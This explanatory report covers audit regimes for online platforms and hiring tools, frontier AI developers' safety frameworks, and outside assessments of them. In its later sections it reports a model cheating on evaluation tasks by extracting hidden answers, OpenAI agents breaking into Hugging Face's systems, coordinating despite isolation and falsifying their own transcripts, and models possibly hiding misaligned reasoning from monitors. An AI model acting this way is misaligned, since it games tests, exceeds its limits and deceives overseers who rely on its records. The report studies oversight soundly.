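The European Union's audit law for large online platforms is more demanding. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, so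 auditors have a legal right to outside-the-box access, which New York's auditors lack. Cen and Alur note that no auditor may serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, and that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a company that receives recommendations has a month to say how it will carry them out or why it will not. An auditor who could not assess some element may leave it out of the opinion but must explain why. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors used this exception to avoid any conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since a regulator may soon contradict them, but readers learned least about the duties where compliance was most in doubt.

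The Act calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risk but does not say how much risk may remain. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment and set up a complaints system. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether the platform, which chooses its own auditor, has done enough for teenagers' mental health.

Article 40 opens a second route that does not depend on the platform's choice of auditor. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. Platforms must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers can choose their own questions, which makes them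 a useful check on the commissioned audits, but they cannot cover every duty every year.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a third approach. Before a "high-risk" system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Cen and Alur note that either the provider or an outside "notified body" performs the assessment, depending partly on whether agreed technical standards exist. Hiring tools are on the high-risk list, and their providers perform the assessment themselves.

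Under the original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools, because the technical standards were not ready. Once the duties apply, the provider will keep the assessment file for the authorities but will not have to publish it. Outsiders will therefore be unable to do for Europe what Gerchick and colleagues did for New York, and the quality of the assessments will depend on how often national authorities ask to see the files.

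### What a duty to audit needs

New York required audits without deciding what they should establish. The most obvious fix is to add an audit criterion. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by adjusting the weights, so a missing audit would be more informative. A minimum alone might give employers with poor results more reason not to publish an audit, so it would need to come with the wider scope and effective enforcement.

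Auditors also need guaranteed access. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues observe that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. The retailer's auditor could comply by calculating a few ratios in a spreadsheet. Cen and Alur add that the rules do not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

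Finally, someone has to check the auditors, because their clients choose and pay them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency in a standard machine-readable format, and that the agency keep all of them on a public website. Old audits would stay available, and an impact ratio of 1.3 or a set of random scores would be much easier to spot. The newer laws on frontier developers involve the same three design choices.

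Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. It has led some employers to measure their results for the first time, and at least one has stopped using automated hiring tools in New York City. Human recruiters now screen that employer's applicants, and no law requires anyone to publish impact ratios for their decisions. Wright and colleagues want employers to report on human review too, because an applicant who opts out of a tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 may be choosing a process with a worse one.

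## Document studies: frontier developers' commitments and the public record

In New York, researchers could not tell which employers had a duty to publish an audit. Frontier developers are easier to study in one respect, because their promises are in writing. Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Anyone can read these documents, but it is much harder to tell from public sources whether the companies keep their promises.

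### What a safety framework contains

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks and found nine parts that they usually contain.

| Part | What the developer describes | Frameworks with this part (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
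| Weight security | Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures to stop users misusing dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop developing a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it avoids underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
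| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to severe harm, such as criminals using it to automate attacks on a power grid. OpenAI uses two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Full elicitation matters because testers who use poor tools or make little effort may miss an ability that would have triggered safeguards.

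METR's count shows only whether a framework includes a given part. For example, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that all twelve frameworks have something on accountability, but seven contain nothing on internal audit.

### Which clauses an outsider can check

An outsider can check some clauses in developers' commitments against the public record. Others are precise enough to test, but only the company has the evidence. The rest set no clear standard, so even an auditor who saw every document could not tell whether the company had met them. The examples below come from the versions that *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists as the latest in September 2026.

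| Clause | Developer and date | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| For major releases, publish "the scope of testing performed, capability evaluations for each Tracked Category" | OpenAI, April 2025 | Public record: look for the report when a model comes out |
| "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" of possible improvements | Microsoft, February 2026 | Inside access: minutes of the discussion |
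| Testers "will report to Amazon senior leadership" any result above a threshold | Amazon, February 2025 | Inside access: the test results and the reports to management |
| "The development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Amazon, February 2025 | Too vague: the clause does not define "appropriate" |
| Determine whether each risk and the overall risk "are acceptable" | xAI, June 2026 | Too vague: the company judges what is acceptable |

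A promise to test before release belongs in the first group only if the developer also publishes the results. A dated report published with the model is good evidence that testing took place, but it does not show how hard the testers tried or whether they had the final version. Checking the clauses in the second group is a job for compliance reviews, in which outsiders check a company's procedures, or for embedded evaluators.

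The most important commitments often combine parts that outsiders can check with parts they cannot. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". The deployment date is public, but OpenAI runs and interprets the tests that determine whether the model reached the threshold, and it also decides what counts as "sufficiently".

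Numbers make a clause much easier to check. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see the mismatch, ask about it and dispute the answer. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with the judgement of acceptability in the last row of the table. Google DeepMind made a similar change in September 2025. One of its thresholds had referred to AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The new version refers only to "historical rates".

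Developers have some reason to avoid precise commitments, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic but point out that it limits what outsiders can assess before something goes wrong. All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

### Scoring the companies

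Two studies have turned such readings into scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the 16 companies that made those commitments. They converted 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

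The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this average, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound. It is high partly because companies whose models produce neither could score full marks without doing anything.

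Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, with firm wording such as "we will" scoring higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

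Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The columns differ so much because they measure different things. The first shows how often a company published evidence that it had acted on a commitment. The second compares the company's written promises with a demanding ideal, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it keeps a third of its promises. A company could score well in the second column while ignoring its own framework.

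The median in the second study was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing clause for every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that many low scores reflect developers' choices more than the limits of current knowledge. No company scored above zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The ranking depends on what the researchers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers practices outside the frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. The scores are also becoming outdated, because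 six of the twelve developers published new versions of their frameworks in 2026, including Anthropic, whose score refers to a version from May 2025.

### What a missing document shows

A score of zero from Wang and colleagues means that their search did not find sufficient public evidence. They stress that the company may still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with an excellent programme for detecting insider threats has good reason not to describe it. OpenAI came first overall but scored zero on the insider-threat indicator. The search may also have missed documents that companies had moved or placed deep in their websites.

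This is the problem of "null compliance" again, but finding no public evidence is a stronger sign of a breach for some promises than for others. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have kept or broken a promise about security. If companies that keep such promises publish evidence 30% of the time, and those that break them never do, then finding nothing lowers the probability that the company kept its promise only from 50% to 41% (0.35/0.85). But a company that kept a promise to publish test results would nearly always leave a public trace. If such companies do so 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The missing document was therefore a serious sign that xAI had not kept that promise, though it did not show that xAI had skipped the tests.

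It is also a mistake to treat a published statement as proof that a company kept its commitment. Wang and colleagues credited companies for constructive steps even if the companies also did things that worked against the commitment. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

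The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks are still limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when the main facts are public, a developer and its critics may interpret a commitment differently. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that OpenAI failed to apply safeguards its framework required.

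Gallagher argues on the group's behalf that, under the Preparedness Framework, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

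OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that were also capable of long-range autonomy (roughly, working alone for long periods), and it had no robust way to measure that ability. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

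The two sides agree about the rating, so more tests of the model's hacking ability would not settle the dispute. An auditor would need to know how OpenAI interpreted the clause before it had a model to release. Drafts and emails from before OpenAI published the framework in April 2025 could show this, as could internal guidance to the staff who applied it. If these records supported OpenAI's account, the auditor might conclude that OpenAI had drafted the clause poorly rather than broken a promise.

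But OpenAI's interpretation creates another difficulty if the safeguards depend on an ability that the company cannot measure reliably, because nobody can then establish when the duty applies. The framework would have to state what OpenAI does until it can measure the ability. A cautious rule would be to assume that the model has the ability until tests show otherwise.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Clearer wording would help with future models but would not settle what the old text required of GPT-5.3-Codex.

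### Why an auditor must fix the version

The commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can depend heavily on the date of the version. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard for certain models. If a model in training became capable enough to need these protections before they were ready, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented" them. This promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

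On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with 3.0 and dropped the unilateral promise. The closest remaining commitment is to delay development and deployment as needed if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Suppose Anthropic had trained a model that needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, while two competitors were close behind. Continuing would have broken version 2.2 of its policy on 23 February, but not the commitment in version 3.0 two days later. An auditor who applied version 3.0 to a January decision would therefore miss a breach, and one who applied version 2.2 to a March decision would report a breach that had not happened. Auditors should judge each decision against the version in force that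 day. They can report separately that the company has since weakened its promise.

Anthropic (2026) publicly announced this change and explained that it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but still achievable. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that the old rules created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the alternative was to slow down while competitors kept building. This concern is reasonable, since a promise that rewards a company for finding no dangerous abilities can distort its tests. But the new version makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its own view of its competitors, which is harder to audit than a rule about its own security.

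Companies' published accounts of changes to their frameworks can leave out a great deal. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account of the revision, which Zhu checked against the changes. These accounts did not fully identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%), including 118 (30%) that they did not cover even with a general description such as "changes to safeguards". Anthropic's account of its move to version 3.0 did not fully identify 58 of 86 material changes, including 27 that it did not mention even in general terms. One of those 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

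Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies fully identified these changes less often than changes that strengthened a commitment, but the difference almost disappears if general mentions also count. Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions, while language models did the initial coding and the independent checks, so other people need to confirm the exact percentages. Zhu does not claim that companies concealed changes on purpose.

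The most reliable record of changes to a policy is a "redline", a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Some edits added oversight. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, authority to request external reviews of the company's risk reports.

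A version number does not always identify the exact text of a document. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced while keeping the same label. In one, Meta had narrowed the scope of its framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them. Auditors should therefore save the file and record its digital fingerprint and the date.

### What makes a promise binding

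A company can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a framework. In Gallagher's view, both laws leave the substance of the frameworks and the verification to the companies.

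The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement addresses vagueness in companies' frameworks, which a duty to follow those frameworks would not. Signatories must also review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an account of what changed and why. The AI Office can therefore compare versions even if the public cannot.

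Under these laws, a developer can have two sets of promises. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher criticises it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and expects Anthropic would easily pass an audit against it. OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. An auditor must therefore specify the document as well as the version. This can be difficult. Anthropic's compliance document lists its changes, but Zhu could not find the three earlier versions on the website that hosts it.

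In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now listed under SpaceX) made further promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
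- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December 2026, the companies and the government's AI task force set the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

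These dates make the accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023, which had no monitoring mechanism. Outsiders will soon be able to ask each company who its auditor is. They may have to wait much longer for results, because the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies making such commitments publish a report after six months on what they have done about each one, but no such report is due by the end of January.

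## Case reports: what outside assessors of frontier developers could see

Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor will see. Frontier developers have so far negotiated access separately for each assessment. METR, the non-profit that compared the safety frameworks, has published detailed accounts of several assessments. Its standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an assessment, so it is an uncommissioned auditor, but it still needs the company's permission for access.

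Four of METR's assessments show how much the terms can vary. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) evaluated Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed little danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered four companies. In June, METR evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed in August, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

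| Assessment | What METR saw | Time | Who chose the questions | Who could redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report | The unredacted report, an internal review, test data, written answers; one staff interview | About ten weeks | METR, about a report Anthropic had written | Anthropic, to protect confidential information |
| Frontier Risk Report | The most capable internal models of four companies, with their raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | One month | METR | The companies |
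| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, a version without its usual guardrails, raw reasoning; written answers | Before release | METR | OpenAI, which had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files; talks with nine researchers | Six days | METR and OpenAI together | OpenAI, for anything not public |

### Reviewing a company's own argument

Anthropic's 2025 report was about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR had to decide whether the evidence supported that conclusion.

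Much of METR's reasoning depended on facts that only Anthropic knew, so METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny, with a short explanation of each answer. Two of the assumptions were that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning but still act on them, which would make monitoring that reasoning less informative.

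Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found the mistake by querying the finished model, and it depended on Anthropic to investigate and report honestly.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the checklist with what they believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak confirmation. If one in five knowledgeable employees knew of a false answer and would say so, METR would miss it 80% of the time with one interview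 and 11% of the time with ten.

Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked for a public opinion on the redactions. METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified. Readers could not see the missing passages, but they had METR's assurance that nothing in them undermined the argument. METR could not directly verify one figure behind that judgement, Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

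METR agreed that the risk was low, but recorded nine minor and three significant disagreements. An earlier draft of its review had listed 17 minor and six significant ones, and Anthropic had dealt with many of them. The remaining disagreements included METR's views that a model might act on hidden aims without writing them down, and that evaluation awareness might have distorted Anthropic's tests more than the company acknowledged. METR considered this unlikely to matter much, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that gets weaker as models become more capable.

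### Later reviews, and four companies at once

METR reviewed later Anthropic reports in March, May, October and November 2026. The May review, which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might automate research and development (METR, 2026), exists in two versions. Anthropic planned to change its report, and the updated review covers the changes METR expected. METR promised another update if anything else in the final text affected its opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, all of it from METR's previous review.

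The reviews have had some effect on public debate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions that the November review, on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development, raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI.

METR also lists two assessments in which outsiders tested a company's controls by spending three weeks attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did it at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found weaknesses that were new to METR. Such tests provide stronger evidence than a review of documents, because a monitoring system can look sound in its documentation and still miss an attack.

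For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An assessor who sees only released products cannot examine these models, which employees may use for months before customers do. Asking four companies similar questions in the same month also makes it harder for one of them to present an unusual practice as normal.

The report opens with a statement that, except where METR says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Other assessors could easily include such a statement, and readers learn much more from it than from blacked-out text. But it can only cover information that METR received, so it would not account for an incident that a company never mentioned.

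### An evaluation that OpenAI had to approve

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden code. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

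| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other test scores suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so when its own test failed, METR relied partly on evidence from the company it was assessing.

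METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. The informal understanding was that they would check for trade secrets, and METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

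Each published report may be honest, but if companies can stop unfavourable ones from appearing, a series of mild reports is weak evidence that the companies are safe. Nothing indicates that OpenAI has blocked a report.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving during internal use and had shared the incidents. But it would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a test before release cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

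### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation came closer to such access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. They established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received test tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass it anyway.

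The two sides had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure.

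A month before the report came out, METR said that investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators received transcripts and spoke with staff, but they could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and withdrawn from its own researchers too. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody from outside could test an explanation by repeating the experiment.

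OpenAI provided better evidence because the investigators complained about what they had first received. It initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps in this evidence in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. If they had stopped after the first visit, their findings would have rested on a sample that OpenAI had selected. They checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

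Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The detected cases were obvious, and the investigators considered larger undetected changes unlikely. In the auditing literature, the person with a motive to alter the log is usually an employee, but here the agents under investigation altered it themselves. An auditor of AI agents therefore needs a copy of the records that the agents cannot access.

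Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so an analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check.

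OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning verbatim more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. This admission is unusually candid, and it is a reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone.

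Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen it beforehand, and their scope did not include checking its claims, so their report does not verify OpenAI's account.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The reader called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and for laws to require this after serious incidents. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this incident. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour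 outside an evaluation.

### The case for working inside the company

In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the organisation, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. It gives three reasons:

- A model can cause severe harm while only the company uses it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
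- Much of the risk depends on the company's controls and habits, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs.
- Evaluation awareness makes the results of the final tests harder to trust.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first reason, since the main model was internal and the attack happened during testing. It also shows a limit of the argument, because OpenAI's employees had all the access an embedded evaluator could ask for, yet according to Fortune, OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An outsider would need the time and tools to look where employees are not looking. Apollo also has an interest in the argument, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

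In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so its independence will need more scrutiny than that of a non-profit that takes no fee.

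On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. They should not hold equity in the company they assess.

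Press reports add some of the terms of access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the company has no veto over the conclusions they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Redaction could let a company remove the evidence for a conclusion it cannot suppress, and readers would then have to take the evaluator's word.

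### OpenAI's four agreements

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This is normal practice for security flaws. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

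Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the assessors' terms in the most detail. The table compares these terms with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Time | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost like the company's own risk team | From October 2026 | Can redact certain sensitive findings; no veto |
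| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | Four months, six people | Can redact confidential evidence; pre-approves which employees Apollo talks to freely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Approves Transluce's staff and any further access; can redact; bars results on internal-only models |

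Apollo Research is to examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. It frames these questions as claims to verify or refute, a method from its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

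Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term, because those models are the main reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on the findings, will receive the full report, but the public will not.

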